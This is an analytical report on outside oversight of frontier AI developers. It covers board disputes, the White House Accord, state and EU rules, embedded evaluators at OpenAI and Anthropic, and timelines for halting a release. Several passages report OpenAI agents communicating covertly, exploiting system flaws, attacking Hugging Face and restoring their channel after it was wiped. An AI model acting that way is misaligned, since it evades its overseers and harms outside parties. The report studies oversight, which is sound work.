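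OpenAI's new directors rejected her version. They had hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The lawyers found that the old board had acted within its discretion in dismissing him, but that his conduct had not required it to. They also found that the decision did not come from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. They criticised the old directors for acting quickly, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, two of the new directors, relied on this review when they answered Toner and McCauley in The Economist that May.

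The two accounts conflict less than each side suggests. Both agree that no particular model prompted the dismissal. The former directors complained that they couldn't judge the safety of any model while they distrusted the person who briefed them, and a review of whether they had a specific safety concern doesn't address that complaint. WilmerHale's criticism of how quickly the directors acted is fair, although they had an obvious reason to act before Altman could rally support, which he did within hours of hearing the news.

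### Axon's ethics board

Axon's ethics board had no veto. Its members were academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials, and they understood that they were "advisory only", in the words of the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). They still credited themselves with helping to keep facial recognition out of Axon's products and to get the company to withdraw a tool that collected data from social media. Axon had rejected their advice on other occasions.

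The board spent more than a year on Project ION, a plan to fit Tasers to drones. Axon proposed a narrow pilot in which police would use the drone only when they might otherwise fire a gun. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against the pilot. The Policing Project's *ION Takeaways* summarises a report in which the members who later resigned explained their reasoning. They accepted that the drone might save lives, but worried that police would misuse it, especially in Black and other minority communities, and that it might lead officers to use force more often. Since Axon could overrule them, they also drew up conditions for a responsible pilot, including a ban on autonomous weapons.

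On May 24, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to station in schools and other public places, with surveillance cameras to help direct them. The board had never evaluated this use. The company gave members two days' notice, according to flyingpenguin's *Ethics Shock*, a blog post that draws on reporting by Protocol. The members begged Axon to hold back and then criticised the plan in public. Rick Smith, the chief executive, had promoted the idea in a 2019 book, according to Fortune (2022).

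On June 6, four days after the announcement, nine members resigned and Axon said it was pausing the project. In MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022), Smith said he had meant to start a conversation, and regretted that members had left before Axon could answer their technical questions. Barry Friedman, a law professor who resigned, replied that Smith was "really just jumping over the head of the board". He said that by Axon's own estimate the drone was a couple of years away, so no emergency justified the rush.

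*Axon Ethics Board members resign* (Henriquez, 2022) gives the board 13 members, but the 8–4 vote against the drone pilot and the members' own report both point to 12. If there were 12, at least one of the nine who resigned had voted for the pilot, and apparently left because Axon announced a different plan without properly consulting the board.

The pause didn't end the project. The members who had resigned published their report while Axon was again promoting weaponised drones at its own conference. In September 2023, The Markup (2023) reported that the company had bought a maker of military drones.

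### Resigning and speaking out

Miles Brundage, one of the nine who left Axon's board, also led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. Fortune (2024) reported that when he left OpenAI in October 2024, he announced that the company was disbanding the team and moving its staff elsewhere. Campbell left too, because she saw no job at OpenAI in which she could continue that work. Unlike an adviser, who mainly gives up a seat by resigning, an employee may also lose the only position from which they can see the problem.

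OpenAI's standard paperwork for departing employees included a non-disparagement clause, and people who refused to sign it risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, which put about $1.7 million at risk, the vast majority of what he owned. After the news site Vox revealed these terms in May 2024, Altman said he was embarrassed not to have known about them, and OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares. The publicity led OpenAI to drop the clause within weeks, which years of private discomfort among staff had evidently not done.

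Public dissent has had less effect on decisions about models. Kokotajlo told Altman in 2023 that OpenAI should "pivot to safety". He says Altman claimed to agree but little changed, and Kokotajlo left the following April. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The attack also contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, whose warnings caught the attention of lawmakers. In response to the October letter from its three dismissed researchers, OpenAI said it "strongly" agreed with their recommendations but stood by the dismissals.

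### What decided each outcome?

| Body | Did managers tell it in time? | What would acting cost? | Did it explain itself publicly? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment Safety Board | No | A dispute with the other company | No | No known delay; approval after the test |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board | Often not | Nearly all of OpenAI's staff | One vague sentence | Chief executive out for five days |
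| Axon's ethics board | Two days before the announcement | The members' own seats | Yes, in detail | Pause after four days |

Judging by the table, formal power was a poor guide to what happened. Axon's members had the least formal power but got the quickest concession, though it was temporary. The Deployment Safety Board never got to use its right of approval, because it relied on Microsoft to ask for approval. Axon's members had time to object before the announcement, and they already knew the subject from a year's work on a related proposal.

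The consequences of acting mattered most in OpenAI's case. The directors could remove Altman but couldn't make anyone work for his successor, and they hadn't settled on one the staff would accept. A body that only wants to delay a launch asks much less of staff, since few engineers would resign over an extra fortnight of testing. OpenAI's committee can therefore probably halt a release more easily than Anthropic's trustees can replace directors, although Amodei told TIME that Anthropic's checks and balances made a crisis like OpenAI's much less likely. A long halt before a stock market listing would be harder to sustain, because it would lower the value of the same employees' shares.

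OpenAI's directors explained themselves in a single sentence, which left employees with only Altman's version of events. Axon's members, by contrast, could publish a vote, a date and a broken commitment. A fuller statement from OpenAI's directors might have won over some of the staff and the press, but it would not obviously have changed the minds of Murati and Sutskever, the two people whose support the board most needed. Both knew most of what the directors knew and still signed the letter against them.

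### How much can three disputes prove?

We know only about disputes that became public, which probably makes oversight look less effective than it usually is. A review board that quietly persuades managers to drop a product leaves little trace, as with some of the advice that Axon took before 2022. The known cases could also make oversight look more effective than it is, because some unapproved tests may never have come out. Kokotajlo's account of one did not emerge until 2024.

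Axon's retreat had other causes. The country was grieving over Uvalde, and the EFF, a digital rights group, had urged people to challenge Smith during his online question session. Axon also lost little by pausing, because the drone was years from sale. An AI company with a finished model and paying customers would lose revenue from the first day of a delay, and resignations alone might not persuade it to wait.

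Much of the evidence on the 2023 crisis comes from people with a stake in how others remember it. Toner and McCauley lost their seats, and the new directors commissioned the review that partly vindicated Altman. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* reported that the 2026 testimony came out in a lawsuit that Musk lost. Testifying under oath makes the witnesses' specific claims more credible, but the verdict didn't settle whether Altman had misled his board.

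None of the three bodies was trying to stop a model that its own tests had shown to be dangerous. According to Campbell, the Indian test was low-risk, and OpenAI's directors never told the staff that a system was unsafe. Employees who refused to follow a board over a vague complaint about candour might follow one that showed them alarming test results, particularly if their own safety teams had produced them. A dispute of that kind would test outside authority much better than the events of 2022 and 2023 did.

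## Do other developers or any laws provide for an outside veto?

Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft have not disclosed any body outside management that can stop a release. The main AI laws in California, New York and the European Union don't give private outsiders that power either. Companies have recently promised more outside scrutiny, some of it by evaluators who work in their offices, but the outsiders can't delay a release themselves.

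### Who approves releases at the other developers?

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, defines "critical capability levels" in its Frontier Safety Framework as points at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Under the September 2025 version, Google makes a model that has reached such a level generally available only after a company governance body has accepted the case for its safety. Google also committed to similar reviews for some large-scale internal uses. But the bodies Google has named for this work, such as Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, are internal.

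In March 2019, Google announced an external council on AI that could only have given advice. It dissolved the council about a week later, after employees objected to one of the members.

Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, a leadership team decides whether to approve a model for release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. Meta's Oversight Board is an outside body with binding powers, but it rules on what people may post on Meta's social networks and has no authority over AI models.

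Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 gives the final decision to the executives responsible for AI governance or their delegates. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 gives responsibility for particular dangers to "risk owners" inside the company. Neither company names an outsider whose consent it needs.

The directors of these companies could still stop a launch, because a board can overrule its managers. But Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, holds most of the shareholder votes at Meta, and Google's two founders hold a majority at its parent company, Alphabet. A director who opposed them over an important model could lose their seat at the next election. Anthropic's founders can't remove the Trust's directors that way.

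### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, executives from the AI developers Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI and the chip company Nvidia joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised to involve outsiders more. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*).

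The one-page Accord commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls do what the company intended. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole system, receives reports from the internal team and the outside evaluator, and makes sure managers fix the problems reported.

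The Accord doesn't expressly let this committee stop a release. Because the committee has to see that problems are fixed, it could reasonably ask managers to hold a model back until they fix one. But managers could propose to launch on schedule and fix the problem afterwards, and the text gives the committee no clear way to refuse. Whether it could insist would depend on the powers the company's board had given it. OpenAI's committee can already halt a release, but at the other companies the directors would have to grant that power.

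The outside auditor's job is also narrow. An auditor can find that a company's monitors work as designed even as the company releases a model that many experts consider too dangerous. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord sets up no common, government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. Each company can therefore choose its own evaluator and agree with it on what to examine.

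Nobody can enforce the Accord in court, though Trump called it "morally binding" and the signatories accepted that governments might later write its measures into law. Koch, who has worked at a frontier developer and now helps whistleblowers at AI companies, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that OpenAI's dismissal of its three safety researchers had exposed the risks of this approach. His argument has some merit, because an outside auditor learns much of what it knows from employees, and the Accord doesn't penalize a company that discourages them from talking.

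The signatories had few deadlines until December 3, when they met members of the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, reported that they agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027. The White House said only that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by the January date to review compliance with the Accord. The first meeting could therefore come four months after the signing, and it need not deal with any particular model.

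OpenAI and Anthropic have both linked their work with outside evaluators to the Accord, and each has a board committee that could plausibly fill the role the Accord describes. Google, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, may also be able to use existing committees, but a committee that already reviews a company's accounts and legal risks would have little time or training for AI safety tests.

### What the laws require

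California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million that develop the largest models must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, use third parties in those assessments, and govern the process internally. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require an independent audit. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required one, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

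SB 53 doesn't require a board to approve a model, but it helps directors find out about problems. Large developers must let employees report dangers anonymously through an internal channel, and must share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The reports would give directors some information that had not passed through the managers responsible for a launch, though it could be up to three months old.

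The law gives no private outsider a veto, but it could make a voluntary one harder to ignore. A large developer has to follow its own published framework, so a company that wrote an outside body's veto into that document could face a civil penalty for releasing a model over that body's objection. The protection would be modest, because the company could remove the veto if it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

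New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives no outsider a veto over releases. It also doesn't require board approval of a release or an independent audit. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. The law still requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

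The European Union goes furthest in telling companies how to organise their oversight. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories to the safety and security chapter agree to make somebody responsible for overseeing the most serious risks. The code suggests a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or another suitably independent body. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

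The chapter also calls for signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, with exceptions, for example when a company can show that a model is about as safe as one that has already passed, or when it has searched properly for an evaluator and can't find one. The company must send a report on each model to the EU's AI Office, but most of that report stays confidential. If the company concludes that a model's risks are unacceptable, it agrees not to go ahead, but neither the overseeing body nor the evaluators have a right to reach that conclusion for it.

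None of these rules requires a developer to let a particular body refuse a release. OpenAI's restructuring agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware did, but the states could insist on that only because OpenAI was a charity that wanted their consent to a new structure. They have no similar leverage over a company that has always been an ordinary business.

### What can regulators stop themselves?

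OpenAI's committee can refuse a release without having to publish its reasons, while a regulator generally needs legal grounds and has to follow a procedure that the company can challenge in court.

The European Commission has the strongest such power in the jurisdictions discussed here. Under the AI Act, it can ask a provider to reduce a model's risks, restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. It can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. But companies don't need its permission to launch a model, so it will usually act on one that is already on sale.

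In the United States, the federal government can examine a model before release only if the company agrees. In June 2026, Trump ordered a system for examining frontier models before their public release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the system as voluntary. The final order allows 30 days for the review. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, an earlier draft proposed 90 days, and Trump delayed signing it after industry objected. A month would be long enough to find some serious problems, but a company could still release its model whatever the findings.

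States can go to court, as California has done over the Hugging Face attack. A court order could in principle restrict how OpenAI tests its models, but it would come only after harm had happened.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Developers have used outside testers for years, but usually on terms that gave the developer a good deal of control. For example, before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, METR (2025) reviewed the company's experiments on whether a criminal could retrain the model to do dangerous things. METR made 17 recommendations, which went to OpenAI's researchers and its internal Safety Advisory Group. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its account of the review.

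Embedded assessors should see more than that, because they work inside the company for weeks or months and can follow up on what they find. On September 12, 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack, Altman promised assessors "employee-like access", as Anthropic had already done. Ten days later, OpenAI published principles for assessors' work, which included time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

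The investigation of the attack had already shown why time on site matters. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that the three investigators from METR and Redwood Research initially had two days in OpenAI's offices and ended up with six. Because there was so much material, they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

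OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR and three research groups new to this arrangement. Apollo Research tests models for deception, Goodfire studies the computations inside a model, and Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether its safeguards would notice | OpenAI selects the employees it may speak to |
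| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It can't publish results on internal-only models |

All four subjects are relevant to what went wrong in July. Apollo, for instance, will put six people inside OpenAI for four months to check four claims, including that no model has tried to subvert its developers during internal use. It can examine training data and checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in its training). METR will choose its own priorities within the selected training run and can search for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. This work is not ordinarily part of a product launch, so it covers a stage where the Safety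 and Security Committee's authority is uncertain.

Even so, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the pilot's terms are not comparable to "employee-like" access. Transluce's staff will have six weeks from early December with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI must also approve each staff member beforehand, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest.

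Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale. She thought only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and pointed out that none could read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use for messaging. Employees, she said, "help you find your blind spots". In May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed messages between agents without understanding them. An assessor who saw that exchange might have asked a question that the team hadn't.

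OpenAI's spokesperson replied that there are no standards yet for embedded assessments and that the company expects to deepen them. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, but if such an employee contacts Apollo's team, the team has to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. This rule might reasonably protect trade secrets, but it would discourage employees from reporting something quietly, particularly so soon after the October dismissals.

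### What may the assessors publish?

Transluce controls the text of its report. OpenAI can read the report first and ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may tell readers if the redactions affected its conclusions, and it will publish a list of the access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace.

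Apollo will publish two reports under similar rules. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the terms. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is better than silence, although readers may find it hard to tell whether the withheld information is dangerous or unimportant.

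Goodfire is less independent. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers find and correct faults. thezvi compares this to contract work and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, which Goodfire reportedly turned down. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a poor substitute for an audit.

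As thezvi notes, none of the assessors in the four arrangements has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI and Transluce intend to run a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model, which would bring it much closer to the committee's own work.

### Do the assessors have a route to the committee?

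If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access, redactions or other conditions, it first raises the matter with its contact at the company. It can then take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee, and if that doesn't resolve it, to the committee directly. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings, including results on internal-only models that the public won't see.

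A report from Transluce would give the committee a second opinion, from outside OpenAI's staff, on whether the company's alignment tests catch deception and other misbehaviour. If the report showed that the tests were missing something serious, the committee could use its own power to require safeguards or halt a release. Christiano and Kolter should be able to follow the technical details.

Transluce can't delay a release. The assessors would have to persuade the committee that the evidence justified a halt. Transluce can appeal to the committee about its terms, but its published terms don't require OpenAI to hold a model back during an appeal or an assessment. The pilot should finish around mid-January 2027, and OpenAI could release several models before then.

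In an earlier post on its work with third parties, OpenAI similarly wrote that their input provides "additional evidence alongside our own assessments" and helps inform its deployment decisions. These assessors advise, which is the weakest of the five grades of power, though an adviser who can also publish is harder to ignore.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic gives METR more freedom than OpenAI does. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with alignment colleagues.

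METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models are built. METR can then publicly describe what kind of material was removed and whether it thinks the redaction was justified. At OpenAI, by contrast, Transluce must leave out all results on internal-only models, even alarming ones.

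METR is the only evaluator on these terms so far. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes a system with three levels. Evaluators at the lowest level, including SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those at the middle level get more information and can publish without permission. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and has begun talks with Hugging Face.

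The published terms don't give METR a veto over a release, a right to delay one, or a route to the Long-Term Benefit Trust like the one Transluce has to OpenAI's committee. The trustees can read whatever METR publishes, and they can ask Anthropic for more under their own agreement with it. If METR is the evaluator Anthropic uses to meet the Accord, its reports should also go to a committee of the board. The safety and risk committee is the obvious candidate, and the Trust chose both of its members.

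METR could therefore make up for some of the Trust's lack of technical expertise. A trustee who read that a model had evaded its monitors could tell the directors the Trust elected, but those directors would still have to win a board vote to delay a launch.

Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. Their access is fairly similar, but the comparison overstates the evaluators' authority. Bank inspectors report to a regulator that can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice and penalise it for refusing. METR's staff work for a nonprofit that can publish a warning, and they have access because Anthropic invited them in.

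## How often do these bodies meet, and could they act within weeks?

OpenAI's committee could probably halt a launch about three weeks after a capability jump, if managers reported the jump promptly and the members held a special session. Anthropic's trustees would need closer to two months if they had to replace a director first, and that could fail. Both estimates depend on how quickly staff notice and report the jump. In the summer of 2026, that took far longer than three weeks. If the jump came during training or internal use, there would be no launch for either body to halt.

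### Meetings, briefings and staff

Kolter has said little about how OpenAI's committee organises its work. He described its powers in his November 2025 interview with O'Brien but gave no meeting schedule and treated its proceedings as confidential. The 2026 review by Not For Private Gain covers each commitment in the restructuring agreements but doesn't give a meeting frequency either.

The committee's work seems to follow the schedule of OpenAI's releases, which is the best clue to how often it meets. According to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* (2024), the company said the committee had reviewed safety tests of o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model, before its launch. Kolter's testimony about a "final review" fits this pattern. The members can therefore expect to hear about a model when it is nearly ready to launch, but there is no similarly obvious time for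 them to review a problem that turns up between launches.

Calling an emergency session is legally easy. Delaware law lets directors and committee members meet by phone or video unless the organisation's rules forbid it. Boards can also act quickly, as four OpenAI directors did in November 2023 when they dismissed Altman without warning him. But the committee's members all serve part-time. Kolter heads a university department and D'Angelo runs a company, so it is much easier for them to find an hour for a call than several days to read test results.

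They also appear to have no staff of their own. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to support its oversight of the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and the people it has announced work on grants and general operations. In September it still had no chief executive. Lack of money can't be the main obstacle, because the Foundation's stake in OpenAI Group was worth close to $200 billion.

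OpenAI Group must provide the Foundation with people and resources under a support agreement that it hasn't published. The campaign's review rates the company "potentially noncompliant" on this commitment. Nathan Calvin, who helped write the review, had told O'Brien ten months earlier that his cautious optimism depended partly on whether Kolter's group could hire staff.

The members have no staff, so they depend on OpenAI's employees to choose and summarise the evidence, and those employees change. The company's head of safety systems announced his departure days before the July attack on Hugging Face. According to a disputed report that Constantin covered, OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team that month. With even two or three analysts of its own, the committee would have had someone to notice that its usual contacts were leaving.

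Anthropic's trustees seem to have more regular contact with the company than their formal powers suggest. Before the IPO, Weinberg, a reporter who covers AI and business, cited one unnamed person familiar with the matter as saying that they often attend board meetings, advise on policy and safety, and earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. That pay suggests a bigger commitment than an occasional meeting. Anthropic also reportedly gives the trustees regular safety briefings.

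The Trust has also added Chris Stubbs, as Kahn (2026) reported in October in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. He should be comfortable with statistical evidence, although judging whether a model has hidden abilities is very different from astrophysics. HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* (2026) reports that there are five trustees, who vote their single share as a unit. They have to settle any disagreement before they can vote.

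Anthropic's safety and risk committee should be the easiest of these bodies to convene, because it has only two members. A Reuters story on the prospectus, carried by the Utah broadcaster KSL, describes the committee but gives no meeting schedule. Boards of large listed companies usually meet about once a quarter, with extra meetings when needed, so quarterly meetings are a reasonable guess. The White House Accord's January target for board committees to meet implies a similar pace.

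### How long is the wait for a scheduled meeting?

If a body meets at regular intervals and a capability jump comes at a random time, the wait until the next meeting could be as long as the full interval and would average half of it. The average wait would be about two weeks for a body that meets monthly and about six and a half weeks for one that meets quarterly.

A quarterly body has about a 15% chance (14 in 91) of meeting within two weeks of a jump, and a monthly body has a little under a 50% chance.

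Uneven schedules lengthen the average wait for the next meeting. If a body meets four times a year, with alternating gaps of 60 and 122 days, a jump that comes at a random time is about twice as likely to fall in a long gap as in a short one. The average wait is then about 51 days, compared with about 46 if the four meetings were evenly spaced. A committee that meets often before launches and rarely between them would have the same problem.

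The timing of real jumps is partly predictable, because a developer decides when a large training run ends and can schedule a review for the following week, which almost eliminates the wait. The half-interval rule fits surprises better, such as an ability that emerges midway through a run or one that staff discover after giving an existing model better tools. Special sessions can shorten the wait for a surprise too, but only after somebody has told the body it needs to meet.

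### A worked example

The time between a jump and a halt has six parts. Staff detect the jump, and someone notifies the outside body. The body convenes, reviews the evidence and decides. Managers or directors then carry out the decision.

The table gives illustrative numbers of days for each part, assuming an organisation that takes the problem seriously. Nobody has measured these times. In the middle column, OpenAI's committee holds a special session and halts a release. In the right-hand column, Anthropic's trustees can't persuade enough directors to delay a launch, so they replace a director.

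| Stage | Committee halts a release | Trust replaces a director |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 7 | 7 |
| Notice to the body | 2 | 5 |
| Convening | 3 | 3 |
| Review of evidence | 7 | 10 |
| Decision | 1 | 21 |
| Enforcement | 1 | 8 |
| **Total days** | **21** | **54** |

The week for detection gives staff time to run their tests and rule out a mistake. OpenAI's managers then need a couple of days to write up the results for Kolter. The committee spends a week reading and asking questions. That may be too short, since the federal government's voluntary reviews allow 30 days and Transluce will have six weeks to assess OpenAI's alignment tests. If the committee also took six weeks, the total would rise from 21 days to 56.

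Without a special session, the committee's total time averages 33 days if it waits for a monthly meeting and 64 days if it waits for a quarterly one. In the quarterly case, the wait is more than twice as long as all the other steps combined.

The Trust needs more time for notice because the known rules don't oblige Anthropic to tell the trustees about an ordinary launch. It also needs more time for review because the trustees have less technical expertise. If the trustees heard about the jump only at the next quarterly board meeting, the notice stage would average 46 days and the total would be 95. If the directors agreed with the trustees and voted for a delay, the total would be about 29 days.

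The largest number in the right-hand column is the three weeks for the decision, which covers the consultation, the search for a successor and the signing of the removal. The eight days for enforcement give the new director time to read the evidence before the board meets and votes. Three weeks is quick for hiring a director of any large company, and the Trust has been much slower. Kreps left the board on May 22, 2026, and loops found the seat still empty on October 7, 138 days later. At that speed the total would be 171 days. The trustees were presumably in no hurry, so the vacancy shows only that they don't keep a list of people ready to start at once, or chose not to use it.

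### The fourth seat

The Trust's route has a weakness that extra time wouldn't fix. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. According to HeadTopics, the qualification is probably there because the Trust directly elects only three of the seven directors. Other stockholders elect another three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which HeadTopics expects the founders to control. In his post on the filing, thezvi also calls one of the Trust's four seats "trickier" than the rest.

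KSL adds that Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee, under a Nasdaq exemption that Anthropic gets because the Trust controls the board. A founder can therefore help decide whether the trustees can use part of their power over the board.

In a dispute over a launch, the trustees can replace any of their three directly elected directors, but three votes out of seven don't make a majority. If the seventh director opposes a delay and the nominating committee refuses to remove them, the trustees have to win over one of the directors they didn't choose. The 54-day example therefore works only if the seventh director already supports a delay and the opponent holds one of the three directly elected seats. This account of the arrangement comes from a second-hand summary of the filing, but it fits both the word "generally" and thezvi's reading.

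A later change could slow the trustees further. According to KSL, once most of the founders have left and their special share is gone, Anthropic's directors will serve three-year terms in three groups. Under Delaware law, stockholders can remove directors from a board like that only for cause, meaning serious misconduct or something close to it, unless the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. If Anthropic's certificate doesn't preserve the Trust's right to remove its directors without cause, trustees who disagree with a director might have to wait years for the term to end.

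### Checking the example against the summer of 2026

Detection took much longer in 2026 than the example assumes. OpenAI took 69 days from its agents' first messages to find that the agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face. If detection had taken that long in the example, the committee's total would be 83 days instead of 21.

Staff normally look harder for capability jumps than for containment failures, because they test every new model for dangerous abilities. In this case the two overlapped, since the agents were finding and using unknown flaws in OpenAI's systems, which is the ability that cyber evaluations try to measure. Not For Private Gain reports that when OpenAI wiped the agents' message board in early July, the agents found another way to communicate three days later. In the example, the committee has the same three days to arrange a call.

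The committee might have been able to act in time if OpenAI's responders had told it about the suspicious activity on June 27. The remaining five stages in the example would have taken 14 days and ended on July 11, the day the attack began. If the responders had first reported it after the server crash on July 4, the decision would have come on July 18, five days after the attack ended. Real members might have acted faster than in this made-up example, but they would have had little time to spare. They would also have needed authority over testing, which the restructuring agreements don't clearly give them.

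Astra is a more encouraging case because OpenAI anticipated the danger. It first warned publicly about the model's cyber abilities 27 days before the release began, which would have been enough time for a special session, with 13 days to spare. A committee that waited for its regular meeting would have needed 26 days on average if it met monthly, and 57 if it met quarterly. If the committee reviewed Astra properly, as Kolter's account of its practice suggests, it either met often that summer or met outside its regular schedule.

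OpenAI has since made detection faster, at least for misbehaviour by agents. Its staff were reading an alert about the September incident within 20 minutes. If employees can now notice a problem in less than an hour, nearly all of the remaining delay comes from the stages that involve the committee. OpenAI hasn't published a rule on which alerts must reach committee members, or how soon. A monitoring system catches only what its designers thought to look for, so a new kind of ability could still go unnoticed for weeks.

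### How quickly does the next model arrive?

OpenAI's main launches of 2026, up to Astra, appear to have come on March 5, April 23, July 9 and September 3, leaving gaps of 49, 77 and 56 days. The committee would take 21 days to act through a special session, or 33 if it met monthly, and both fit comfortably into any of these gaps. If it met quarterly, it would typically take 64 days, longer than two of the three gaps, so it would often still be working on one model when the next was ready.

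The Trust's 54 days are longer than the shortest gap and only two days shorter than the most recent one. By the time the trustees had changed the board, the company might have moved on to a model that made their evidence out of date. Stopping a launch could still do some good, because the new directors would still be there for the next one.

The gaps between releases may be getting shorter. About 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra, Beaumont reported that the company had decided to delay GPT-6.1 Astra, so it had evidently thought another launch was close. Thezvi was already expecting GPT-6.2 models when he wrote about Anthropic's filing a few weeks later. Smaller updates need less review than a new generation of models, but managers will usually decide which kind a release is before the committee hears about it.

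Release dates depend partly on marketing, so they are a rough guide to how quickly models improve. A better comparison uses the doubling time of some measure of ability, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. If that measure doubles every *d* days and a body takes *t* days to act, the measure grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) before the body acts.

If ability doubled every 120 days, a model under development would improve by about 13% during the committee's 21 days, 37% during the Trust's 54 and 45% during the quarterly committee's 64. The evidence the members had read would still be broadly accurate after 21 days, but they might want newer tests after 54 or 64. With a 30-day doubling time, which would count as a capability jump if it lasted, ability would grow by factors of 1.6, 3.5 and 4.4 over the same three delays. The trustees would then be voting on the safety of a system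 less than a third as capable as the one in the company's laboratory.

The formula probably overstates the problem for a finished model awaiting release, because its weights don't change during the review. The model can still gain abilities when staff connect it to better tools, but the committee could attach conditions about those tools to its approval. The formula matters more for a company's overall position, since engineers keep working on the next model while outside members review the last one.

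### What happens if the body is late?

Under an approval rule, a late answer delays the launch. Under an objection rule, it arrives after the launch and may not matter.

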